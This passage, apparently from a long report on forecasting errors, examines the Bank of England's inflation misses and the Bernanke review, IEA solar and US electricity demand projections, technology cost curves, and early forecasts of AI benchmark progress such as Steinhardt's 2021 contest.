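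Bank staff estimated the 4-point effect of energy prices using their 2025 model, which they had improved after the surge. Suppose that the 2021 model, given the correct energy prices, would have raised its inflation forecast by only 3 points. Then the wrong prices would have caused 3 points of the error, and the old model's weak response to prices would have caused 1 point, but the estimate from the 2025 model would attribute all 4 points to energy prices. Bank staff also ran the conditioning assumptions as a group through the 2021 models, which is a fairer test of the original forecast.

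The prices that the UK's trading partners charge for their exports rose much faster than Bank staff had expected. On the usual assumptions about how import costs affect UK prices, this would have added almost 1 percentage point to inflation. Staff think the true effect was about 3 points, because firms passed on their higher costs faster and more fully than before. The other 2 points or so came from a relationship that had changed, at least temporarily, rather than from a wrong input.

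On these estimates, surprising inputs explain roughly 5 of the 8.2 points, if the 2025 model's response to energy prices is also right for 2021. A stronger response to global prices explains about 2 points. Bank staff offer plausible reasons for that response, including that there were shortages and that nearly all firms faced higher costs at once. A model that assumes the same proportional response to small and large shocks would miss the stronger response even if the economy's underlying behaviour had not changed. A label such as "global factors" covers both a surprise in import prices and a failure to predict how UK firms would react to it.

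Reruns explain much less of the error after the peak. For forecasts made since August 2021, inflation two years ahead has been nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast on average, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices can't explain this, because they fell faster than the Bank assumed in its forecasts between November 2021 and August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The other conditioning assumptions also explain little of the error.

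Bank staff think second-round effects were an important cause. Higher prices led workers to expect more inflation and seek higher wages, which raised firms' costs and prices again. To estimate this effect, staff used a UK version of a model by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, in which wages, prices and expected inflation affect each other. In their simulations, inflation in late 2023 was nearly 1 percentage point higher with the feedback from prices to wages than without it.

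A lasting change is still possible. The staff suggest that workers may have become more resistant to cuts in real wages, that people may now form their expectations of inflation differently, or that firms may raise prices more for a given rise in wages. The staff had only 13 errors for forecasts one year ahead and five for forecasts three years ahead, and many of these overlap, so they can't tell from the errors whether a lasting change has occurred. The Bank's policy committee expects the second-round effects to fade by the end of 2027. If forecasts that assume this are still too low after that date, a change of regime will become a more likely explanation.

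### Regressing errors on a suspected cause

Another way to find a fault in a model is to check whether its errors are larger where a particular cause was stronger. Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh did this in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), while Blanchard was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Many European governments had cut spending and raised taxes after the financial crisis. Blanchard and Leigh suspected that forecasters had assumed too small a fiscal multiplier, which is the output lost for each unit of such tightening.

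Suppose that forecasters assume a multiplier of m̂ when the true value is m. If country i plans a tightening of F_i per cent of GDP, they will underestimate the loss of output by (m − m̂)F_i. The error in the growth forecast can therefore be written as

e_i = α + βF_i + u_i

with β = −(m − m̂). If forecasters have the right multiplier, β is zero. Blanchard and Leigh estimated a β of about −1.1 across 26 European economies, so each percentage point of planned tightening went with growth about 1.1 points below forecast over 2010 and 2011. If forecasters had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, as the IMF economists thought likely, the true value was about 1.6.

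They used the tightening forecasters expected rather than what took place, because a government may cut spending further when growth disappoints, which would make actual cuts partly a result of the forecast error. Planned cuts were also known when the forecasts were made. As Kanngiesser and Willems explain, an efficient forecaster's errors should be unrelated to any of its own predictions for other variables.

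The regression can still identify the wrong cause, because countries that planned large cuts often also had weak banks and rising borrowing costs, which might have reduced growth by more than forecasters expected. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) examined its own errors in a 2014 review, *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*. The review found little evidence that underestimating the effect of fiscal tightening had contributed much to the errors during the recovery. It attributed them more to the repeated assumption that the euro area crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth was weaker than forecast in European countries whose borrowing costs were higher than the OECD had assumed.

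The two reviews examined different forecasts, so both could be right. But a government deciding whether to cut spending would have drawn different lessons from them, because using too low a multiplier is a fault in the model, while underestimating how long a crisis will last is an error in a conditioning assumption.

Kanngiesser and Willems applied Blanchard and Leigh's method to the Bank's forecasts from late 2011 to early 2024. They regressed the errors in its inflation forecasts on its forecasts of wage growth, unemployment and output two quarters ahead. When the Bank forecast faster wage growth, inflation two and three years ahead tended to be higher than it had predicted. This suggests that the Bank underestimated how much of a wage rise firms pass on to prices. When it forecast higher unemployment, inflation tended to be lower than predicted, which suggests that it also underestimated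 the strength of the link between unemployment and inflation, known as the Phillips curve.

Using all the forecasts since 1997 reverses the Phillips curve result. Over that period, the Bank seems to have assumed too strong a link. Either the true relationship strengthened over time, or the Bank had weakened it too much in its models, or both. Another possible explanation for the later result is that the Bank had the slope right but overestimated the rate of unemployment at which inflation is stable.

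Kanngiesser and Willems used a regression that gives less weight to unusual observations, which in this sample are mainly the large errors from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. This prevents a few quarters from determining the result, but it also reduces the influence of the quarters in which a change of regime would be easiest to see.

In the IMF study *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (2023), Christoffer Koch and Diaa Noureldin examined the IMF's own inflation forecasts for a large group of countries from early 2021 to late 2022. They found that the forecasts were biased and that forecasters had revised them too little as new data came in. They linked the 2021 errors in core inflation, which leaves out energy and food prices, to a stronger recovery in demand than expected, strained supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and tight labour markets.

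Most of those explanations rely on information that arrived after the forecasts. But Koch and Noureldin also found that, among advanced economies, core inflation exceeded forecasts by more where governments had announced larger pandemic stimulus packages in 2020. Forecasters already knew the size of those packages. Koch and Noureldin warn that the relationship depends on a few large economies, but if it is real, forecasters could have avoided some of the error.

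Koch and Noureldin's results are hard to compare directly with the Bank's. Energy prices dominate the Bank's account because its staff studied headline inflation in a country that depends heavily on gas. Koch and Noureldin removed energy prices, so they had more reason to look at demand. Both choices are reasonable, but each partly determines which causes a review can find.

### Post-mortems of the 2008 crisis

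Reviewers can't identify every cause of a forecast error from numbers and equations. They have to use documents and interviews to find out whether forecasters considered a danger and dismissed it, or whether nobody thought to study it.

In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (2011), Simon Potter, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave three main reasons why the bank's staff had missed the recession. They had studied the rise in US house prices and found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so they played down the risk of a large fall. They had done too little work on the rapid growth of new kinds of mortgage lending. They had also given too little weight to how losses in the financial system and a weakening economy could reinforce each other. Potter added that years of apparent stability during the Great Moderation had made forecasters complacent.

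In the Bank of England's *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability* (2012), David Stockton, formerly the Federal Reserve's head of research, judged the Bank's forecasting process fundamentally sound. But he thought the shocks of the previous few years had exposed weaknesses that would have been hard to detect, or would have mattered little, in calmer times.

This method is especially prone to hindsight bias. Everyone writing in 2011 knew that US house prices had collapsed, so research that had found no overvaluation looked obviously mistaken. To judge whether forecasters should have warned of a crash, we would also need to examine housing booms that did not end in a financial crisis. House prices in Australia and Canada rose sharply in the 2000s without a collapse on the American scale, so a forecaster who predicted a crash after every boom would have been wrong about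 both countries.

The OECD's economists reduced this problem by comparing many countries. They found that forecasts during the crisis years overestimated growth by more in economies that were more open to trade and had a larger presence of foreign banks. Their comparison at least tests a proposed cause against countries where it was weak. But they too chose which characteristics to compare after seeing the crisis, and the links they found may not hold in the next one.

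### Does equal failure clear the forecasters?

Bernanke and his colleagues held about 60 interviews, and he spent three weeks at the Bank and attended the meetings where its committee set interest rates. He then compared the Bank's forecasts with those of other central banks and private forecasters. The table shows the RMSE of inflation forecasts one year ahead.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
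|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Private UK forecasters (consensus) | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Swedish Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

All the forecasters compared became much less accurate, and the Bank of England was near the middle. Its errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the private UK consensus. If the Bank's own model or management had been the main problem, forecasters elsewhere should have done better. Bernanke concluded that global shocks had mattered more than local factors, and that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable".

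This is good evidence that the errors did not come from a fault unique to the Bank. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could have made better forecasts, because forecasters who shared a wrong assumption would also fail together. Bernanke accepts this, writing that any deficiencies in methods or analysis that contributed to the errors were typical of central banks in general.

The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* argues that the Bank of England initially treated the rise in inflation as temporary, probably because it had too much faith that people would continue to expect low inflation. Bernanke recommends that the Bank's future models not assume that long-term inflation expectations are always well anchored. Coroneo notes that the Bank and private forecasters may have made similar errors partly because they relied on the same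 market expectations of interest rates.

Energy futures prices provide some independent support for the institutions' claim that the rise in energy prices, which accounts for about half of the Bank's peak error, was hard to foresee. Traders in these futures have money at stake and don't use central banks' models, yet prices in mid-2021 gave little indication of what gas would cost a year later. This evidence doesn't help explain why inflation remained high after energy prices had fallen.

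Bernanke proposes a test for groupthink that can be applied to the Bank's 2026 findings. Groupthink is probably not an issue if forecast errors come mainly from unpredictable changes in outside variables such as energy prices, but the Bank may need to pay more attention to other points of view if the errors come from repeated failures to correct faulty models or judgements. By this test, the peak error of 2022 mostly does not suggest groupthink, although the underestimated response to import prices is a partial exception. The later errors in inflation and wages point more towards groupthink, because correcting the inputs removes little of them and they kept the same sign for several years, but they could also reflect slow learning about an unusual episode.

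### Bernanke's recommendations and the Bank's response

Bernanke was much more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts than of their accuracy. He found outdated software, poorly maintained models and a patchwork of fixes that left staff little time to study past errors. He also thought the process encouraged what he called incrementalism. Staff began each quarter with the previous forecast, made small changes, and used judgement to correct the models when their results were implausible. Gradual changes usually make sense, but they can make staff slower to recognise that the economy has changed. Repeated corrections can also hide a broken model, because the published forecast may look reasonable for a while.

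He made 12 recommendations. Four concern data, software and models, including how to model wages, energy, finance and supply more realistically. Three concern the forecasts that policymakers see, and include regular analysis of significant errors and more use of alternative scenarios. Another four would change what the Bank publishes, mainly by giving less prominence to the central forecast. In the last, he advised the Bank to make the changes in stages, beginning with its infrastructure.

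Bernanke's recommendation to analyse errors matters most for detecting a break. He wants staff to concentrate on errors that wrong conditioning assumptions can't explain, and to meet policymakers routinely to discuss whether the structure of the economy has changed. Making someone responsible for raising that question might help with forecasters' tendency to wait for more evidence, though they would still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

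Many economists thought the review should have gone further. *The Bernanke Review*, edited by Aikman and Barwell, collects responses from economists who follow the Bank. David Hendry, whose work on location shifts is discussed earlier, and John Muellbauer asked how the Bank could have needed such basic advice on managing data and developing models. The journalist Chris Giles asked how the Bank's managers had let its modelling get into such a mess. An economist whom the editors don't name argued that presenting the forecasts differently would not have prevented the errors, because the Bank had misjudged the state of the economy and the effects of its own bond purchases.

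The contributors also disagreed about Bernanke's proposal to drop fan charts, which show bands of probability around the central forecast. He found them conceptually weak and thought the public paid them little attention. David Aikman replied that evaluators can at least check fan charts over time by counting how often outcomes fall inside each band. It is less clear how they could hold the Bank to account for a scenario without a stated probability.

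The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations of Bernanke's review on the day it was published. The Bank accepted that a framework that works well when shocks are small may do worse when shocks are large or when structural changes transform the economy. It gave the emergence of artificial intelligence as one example of such a change.

The Bank has since changed how it produces and uses forecasts. Its staff have improved the treatment of energy in COMPASS and built a new model of global export prices. When advising on interest rates, they now assume that a change in Bank Rate affects the economy sooner. They also review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year and use scenarios more systematically. The published forecast used to represent the policy committee's best collective judgement, but now it only has to be a baseline that most members consider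 reasonable.

These changes mostly address what went wrong between 2021 and 2023. They should help if energy prices surge again, but there is little evidence yet on whether they would help after a different kind of break.

Earlier reviews also suggest that finding an error is easier than deciding what to do about it. In 2015 the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office reported that the Bank's unemployment forecasts tended to be too high, and they remained so over the following decade. For 2015 to 2019, unemployment averaged one percentage point below the three-year-ahead forecasts, so a correction would have made them more accurate.

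The same office had also found that wage growth kept falling short of the Bank's forecasts. This continued from 2015 to 2019, when wage growth was on average 0.8 points lower than the Bank had forecast two years earlier. From 2022 to 2025, it was on average 3.1 points higher. If the Bank had responded to the earlier errors by permanently lowering its wage forecasts by 0.8 points, the later average error would have been nearly 4 points.

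## Track records of technology forecasts

Solar power and US electricity demand both have long records of dated forecasts that we can compare with what happened. Solar forecasts were too low for a decade or more because forecasters expected fast growth to stop. Electricity demand forecasts were too high, also for a decade or more, because planners kept expecting fast growth after it had stopped.

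### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* whose solar projections became notorious for repeating the same error. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the agency kept raising its starting point to match the latest installations, but each time projected that yearly installations would stay about level.

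In 2014 the world installed 130 gigawatts (GW) of renewable power. The IEA's 2015 Outlook projected 144 GW a year through 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015). By 2018 the world was adding about 100 GW of solar alone each year. The IEA's main scenario that year projected that annual solar additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the world added more than 600 GW.

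Estimates of this figure vary. The IEA estimated 605 GW in April 2026, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), and 634 GW by the autumn. The research firm BloombergNEF counts 655 GW. These differences of at most 50 GW are small compared with an error of more than 500 GW.

Private forecasters also underestimated solar installations. In 2019 BloombergNEF expected the world to install 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and by late 2021 it had raised that forecast to 160 to 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the industry had passed that level by 2021.

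Yearly solar additions grew at a fairly steady rate, by about 25 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018 and by nearly 30 per cent a year from 2018 to 2025. Solar therefore stayed in one regime throughout, although people often describe the IEA's error as a failure to foresee a revolution. By forecasting flat additions, the IEA was predicting a structural break every year, and for more than a decade none came.

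Growth did stop in 2026, at least for a year, and forecasters who had adjusted to fast growth made forecasts that were too high. The table shows successive BloombergNEF forecasts of solar additions in 2026. The last row comes from Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) and the others from pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Forecast for 2026 (GW) |
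|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 753 |
| December 2025 | 649 |
| October 2026 | 584 |
| November 2026 | 556 |

The main cause was a change of policy in China, which had installed over 60 per cent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Øvrebø explains that China now makes solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, for much less than they used to get. BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall by 37 per cent. The IEA expects 547 GW of new solar capacity worldwide, the first fall in its figures for more than a decade.

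In *Predicting Solar*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux shows how badly simple extrapolation did. Cremieux wrote the post in under an hour, so the calculations need checking, but they are a useful comparison. Extending the past trend gave a prediction of 772 GW of additions for 2026. The latest Outlook has additions staying at about 600 GW a year until 2040, which is much closer to the likely outcome.

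A single bad year can't show whether the old trend has ended. Developers in China rushed to finish projects in 2025 before the new prices took effect, which raised that year's total and lowered the next year's. The IEA expects additions of 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, while Cremieux's model gives 780 to 940 GW.

Even projections in which annual additions stay flat imply a lot of new solar power. If governments carry out the policies they have announced, the IEA expects solar output to rise from 2,723 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 9,381 TWh in 2035, an average increase of about 670 TWh a year, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Steady additions make total output grow in a straight line, and it would curve upwards only if the additions themselves grew.

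### Are the IEA's scenarios forecasts?

The IEA denies that its scenarios are forecasts. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, told critics in 2015 that the projections reflect the support governments are giving when the agency makes them (*Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, pv magazine). The agency repeated in its 2024 Outlook that readers should not treat any of its scenarios as a forecast (*Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, Carbon Brief).

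Policy changes explain only part of the IEA's error. Each scenario is a conditional forecast, and governments adopted stronger policies than the main scenarios assumed, so it would be unfair to blame the agency's model for that part. But the IEA also publishes scenarios with much stronger climate policies. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the Outlooks since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios had greatly underestimated solar. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie were free to predict new policies, and their forecasts were also too low.

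The IEA's scenarios also contain judgements that have little to do with policy. In its 2025 Outlook, the IEA projected that if governments kept only existing policies, yearly solar additions would stall at about their 2024 level. pv magazine reports that the main reason was that solar power is getting harder to fit into electricity grids. This prediction about engineering and markets can be right or wrong even if no government changes a law.

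A forecast is less useful for planning if it depends on a condition that never holds. If governments strengthen support for solar year after year, someone deciding how much grid to build needs a forecast that allows for this. The IEA publishes such forecasts in a separate market report, and the latest is for 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026). Critics will be able to compare that figure with actual installations without arguing over whether it was meant as a forecast.

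### Electricity demand in the United States

US electricity sales rose from about 690 TWh in 1960 to about 1,710 TWh in 1973, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). That is 7.3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles demand every decade. Large power stations took up to ten years to plan and build, so utilities had to decide in the early 1970s how much capacity they would need in the early 1980s. In 1974 the industry's reliability council, NERC, expected demand to keep growing by more than 7 per cent a year. Over the following decade, sales grew by only about 2.3 per cent a year.

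NERC lowered its ten-year demand forecast each year, but not by enough. When plotted together, the successive forecasts fan out above actual demand, and Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck named them *The NERC Fan* in a 1985 paper. The IEA's solar projections also form a fan, but they fall below the actual outcomes.

The oil shock of 1973 raised fuel costs, and electricity became more expensive after decades of falling real prices. Economic growth also slowed. At first planners could reasonably blame weak demand on the recession of 1973 to 1975 and expect a rebound, but by 1980 that view was much harder to defend.

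The mistake was expensive because utilities had already ordered the power stations. They eventually cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, started building five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

Demand growth later slowed again. In the mid-2000s the EIA expected growth of around 1.5 per cent a year, which would have raised sales by about a fifth over twelve years. Sales actually rose by about 1 per cent in total between 2007 and 2019. More efficient lighting and appliances, a long recession and the decline of heavy industry all contributed.

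Planners may have been slow to respond to data centres because they were used to flat demand. In 2022, utilities and grid operators expected peak demand to grow by 23 GW over five years, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies, which adds up the plans they file. The five-year forecast rose to 128 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in late 2025. NERC's forecast of ten-year growth in summer peak demand rose from 132 GW in its 2024 assessment to 224 GW in the one published in early 2026.

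A run of upward revisions could mean that planners are still underreacting to a real break. It could also mean that they are counting projects nobody will build, since a developer may ask several utilities to power the same data centre. Grid Strategies thought the 2025 figures probably overstated data-centre demand for this reason. Cremieux found a similar problem with solar projects. Planning permissions in the UK implied 17 GW of new solar in 2025, but developers built less than 1 GW.

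Forecasters have also been wrong about how much electricity computers would use. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used at least 8 per cent of US electricity and that the digital economy could use half within a decade. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the claim and found that office and network equipment used about 3 per cent. Computing then grew enormously, but more efficient equipment offset most of the added demand for electricity. This doesn't show that the current forecasts are too high, because AI chips use far more power than office computers did and utilities can already see some of the new demand. Nobody can score most of the current forecasts until about 2030.

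### When extending the trend was the mistake

Forecasters need more than a general rule to trust or distrust trends. For each record, the table compares a naive forecast that keeps the starting value with one that keeps the previous growth rate.

| Series | Starting value | Forecast if growth stops | Forecast if growth continues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World solar additions, 2018 to 2025 (GW a year) | 100 | 100 | 500–700 | 605–655 |
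| US electricity sales, 1973 to 1983 (TWh a year) | 1,710 | 1,710 | 3,450 | 2,150 |

The solar range depends on the starting year, since growth was faster from 2008 to 2018 than from 2010 to 2018. Either way, extending the exponential trend was right, and forecasts that it would flatten were badly wrong. For electricity, extending the trend gave a forecast 60 per cent too high, which was further off than a forecast of no growth would have been. US sales didn't reach the forecast level until the early 2000s.

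Both groups believed they were extrapolating from the past. The utilities assumed a constant growth rate, while the IEA in effect assumed a constant number of gigawatts added each year. So before asking whether a forecaster has anchored on a past regime, we need to know what they expect to stay constant.

It would help if the data showed in advance when growth was about to slow. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth is fast at first and slows as the technology approaches a ceiling K. In the simplest version, the growth rate of a quantity y is

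growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

If an S-curve starts with growth of 30 per cent a year, growth is still 27 per cent when the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling. Yearly growth in solar additions has varied by far more than those three points, so early data give almost no information about the ceiling. Cremieux fitted S-curves across countries and estimated that solar would level off at 6 per cent of electricity using data up to 2015, 9 per cent using data up to 2020, and 22 per cent using data up to today. In each of those years, the leading country had already passed the estimate.

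Checking whether the cause of growth is still present may be more useful than fitting curves. Falling real prices had encouraged Americans to use more electricity, but in the early 1970s prices began to rise. Solar panels kept getting cheaper until 2025, so the main reason for buying them remained. But it is easier to identify the right cause afterwards. In 2015 a sceptic could have pointed out that solar depended on subsidies and that governments were cutting them.

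### Wright's law

Forecasts of solar power depend heavily on forecasts of its cost. The best-known rule for forecasting costs comes from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who observed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. Wright's law says that

C = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−w)

where x is everything produced so far, C is the cost of a unit, and C₀ and x₀ are their starting values. The exponent w determines how fast costs fall. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.8, so the cost falls by 20 per cent. Suppose panels cost $1 per watt when the world has made 100 GW of them. At 800 GW, after three doublings, they should cost 0.8³ ≈ $0.51.

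Researchers often compare Wright's law with a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. The two rules give nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially. For example, if the exponent w in Wright's law is 0.32 and cumulative production grows by 30 per cent a year, cost also falls by a fixed percentage under Wright's law, about 8 per cent a year.

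Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If the world has 3,000 GW of solar and adds 600 GW every year, capacity will take five years to double and another ten to double again. Under Wright's law, cost falls by about 4 per cent a year during the first doubling and about 2 per cent a year during the second, while a forecaster using Moore's law would still predict a fall of 8 per cent a year.

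*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the errors of both rules across a large set of products and finds them highly correlated. Wright's law had an advantage in that test because it used production figures from after the date of the forecast, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Someone who had used the IEA's projections of solar additions instead would have predicted costs that were too high. A good fit also doesn't prove that production makes things cheaper, since lower costs increase sales and research elsewhere may cause both.

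### How well do cost trends predict?

A forecast that extends a trend needs an honest range around it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) derives one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that cost changes each year by a constant trend plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and m years of data are available to estimate the trend, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has a variance of

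σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is noise that accumulates over the forecast period. The second is error in the estimated trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Suppose a forecaster has 20 years of data with that trend and σ is 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37 per cent of today's cost, with a two-thirds chance of between 21 and 66 per cent. The 95 per cent range runs from about 12 per cent of today's cost to slightly above it.

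That range is wide, but it assumes that the trend won't change. If the trend shifts by 5 percentage points a year, the error grows by about 5 per cent of the cost every year, in the same direction. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) shows that the cost of building US coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose until about 1990. A forecaster who extrapolated from almost seventy years of data in 1970 would have got the direction wrong for the next two decades.

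Experts and complicated models have often done worse than simple trends. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and climate together. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

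Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 per cent a year leaves 77 per cent of the original cost, and a fall of 15 per cent a year leaves 20 per cent. Extending the 10 per cent trend would have given 35 per cent, which is much closer but still too high. Part of the models' error came from limits that their builders had imposed, such as minimum costs for solar and maximum rates at which it could spread. By imposing these seemingly cautious limits, the builders were predicting that the trend would break.

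In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used past surveys in which experts had given ranges for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. They compared these ranges with the forecasts that Wright's law and Moore's law would have produced at the time.

Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it should have contained the actual cost about nine times in ten. The simple models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were also closer. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But almost all the forecasts underestimated progress, whichever method produced them. Six technologies in a single year are also a small sample, especially since the same policies affected several of them.

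Forecast ranges that were reliable in the past can become less reliable after growth accelerates. Cremieux tested his solar forecasting method on earlier years, using only what was known at the time. His ranges contained the outcome 95 per cent of the time until 2023, but 82 per cent of the time after that year's surge in solar building.

### Breaks that did not come on time

The solar forecasts above predicted too little change, but forecasts for nuclear power predicted too much. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". By the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the actual number was 104.

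The commission wrongly assumed that electricity demand would keep growing at its past rate and that reactors would get cheaper as companies built more of them. American reactors became more expensive, as builders changed designs during construction and regulators added requirements. The two most recent, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

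Forecasts of a large nuclear industry were plausible. France built more than 50 reactors in about two decades and came to get around 70 per cent of its electricity from them. But Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that France's later reactors cost more to build than its earlier ones. Other researchers have found that costs fell in South Korea. Wright's law seems to work best for small products that factories make in large numbers. Reactors are huge construction projects, and few countries have built the same design many times.

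Driverless cars are a more recent case. In the 2010s, several technology and car companies announced dates by which people would be using them.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people would have access within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
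| Ford | 2016 | Driverless cars in large numbers for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing its system, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be driverless within five years | Human drivers still gave nearly all rides in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

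In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, about eight times as many as in spring 2024. Those rides covered well under 0.1 per cent of the distance Americans drive. Brin's forecast was three years too early if service in one suburb counts, and Zimmer's has not come true five years after its deadline.

These forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. By the mid-2010s, engineers had cars that could handle most roads, but a company can't remove the driver until the car can also handle rare situations, and each new city brings more of them. A forecast in 2022, after Argo closed, that driverless cars would never work would have been worse than Brin's.

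The people in the table also had a reason to be optimistic in public, because they needed investors and staff. Their announcements are therefore weak evidence of what a disinterested forecaster would have said. But they do show that predictions of a technological break can all be too early, just as economic forecasts can all be too late.

### Which forecasts people remember

Lists of famous misses are weak evidence of how often forecasters are wrong, because people rarely remember correct forecasts that were unsurprising. The IEA's underestimates of solar growth are widely known among people who write about forecasting, while a forecast that most cars would still run on petrol in 2020 is largely forgotten.

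Suppose Anna and Ben each make ten-year forecasts for the same 100 trends, and ten of the trends break. Anna always predicts that the trend will continue, so she is right about 90 of them. Ben predicts 20 breaks and gets five right. He is also right about 75 of the trends that continued, for a total of 80. A historian who looks only at the ten breaks will find that Anna missed all of them and Ben foresaw half, and may conclude that Ben is the better forecaster.

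A regulator who remembers the utilities' cancelled reactors might accept three false alarms for each real break, if missing a break does much more harm than a false alarm. But we can judge that only with a list that includes all 100 trends.

One way around the problem is to score a complete list of predictions made in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of judges score the list. The judges rated fewer than half of the predictions as good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. Computing followed a steady trend that Kahn and Wiener could extend. But their list contains only predictions of change, so we can't use it to judge how well they would have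 predicted what would stay the same.

Tests of cost trends also have a selection problem. They can use only technologies with long price records, which companies seldom keep for failed products. *How predictable is technological progress?* narrows the sample further, from 66 technologies to 53, by dropping those whose costs had not clearly fallen. Its error ranges therefore describe technologies that had already been improving for years, and a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new technology will be one of them.

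## Forecasts of AI capabilities, scored against outcomes

Most scored forecasts about AI concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but the record of forecasts covers only about five years. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated progress. A larger group forecast 2025 scores much more accurately, but early results for 2026 suggest that many forecasts are too low again. AI 2027, the best-known scenario of rapid AI development, has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred.

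### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tests whether a model can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether it can classify images altered to cause errors. The table gives the first year's results, from Steinhardt (2022), *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

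| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | About 68 |
| Video (Something Something v2) | 73.0 | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4 | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9 per cent when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They had predicted that no model would pass 50 per cent until 2025. Steinhardt thought even that forecast was surprisingly fast, and he believes the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted less progress.

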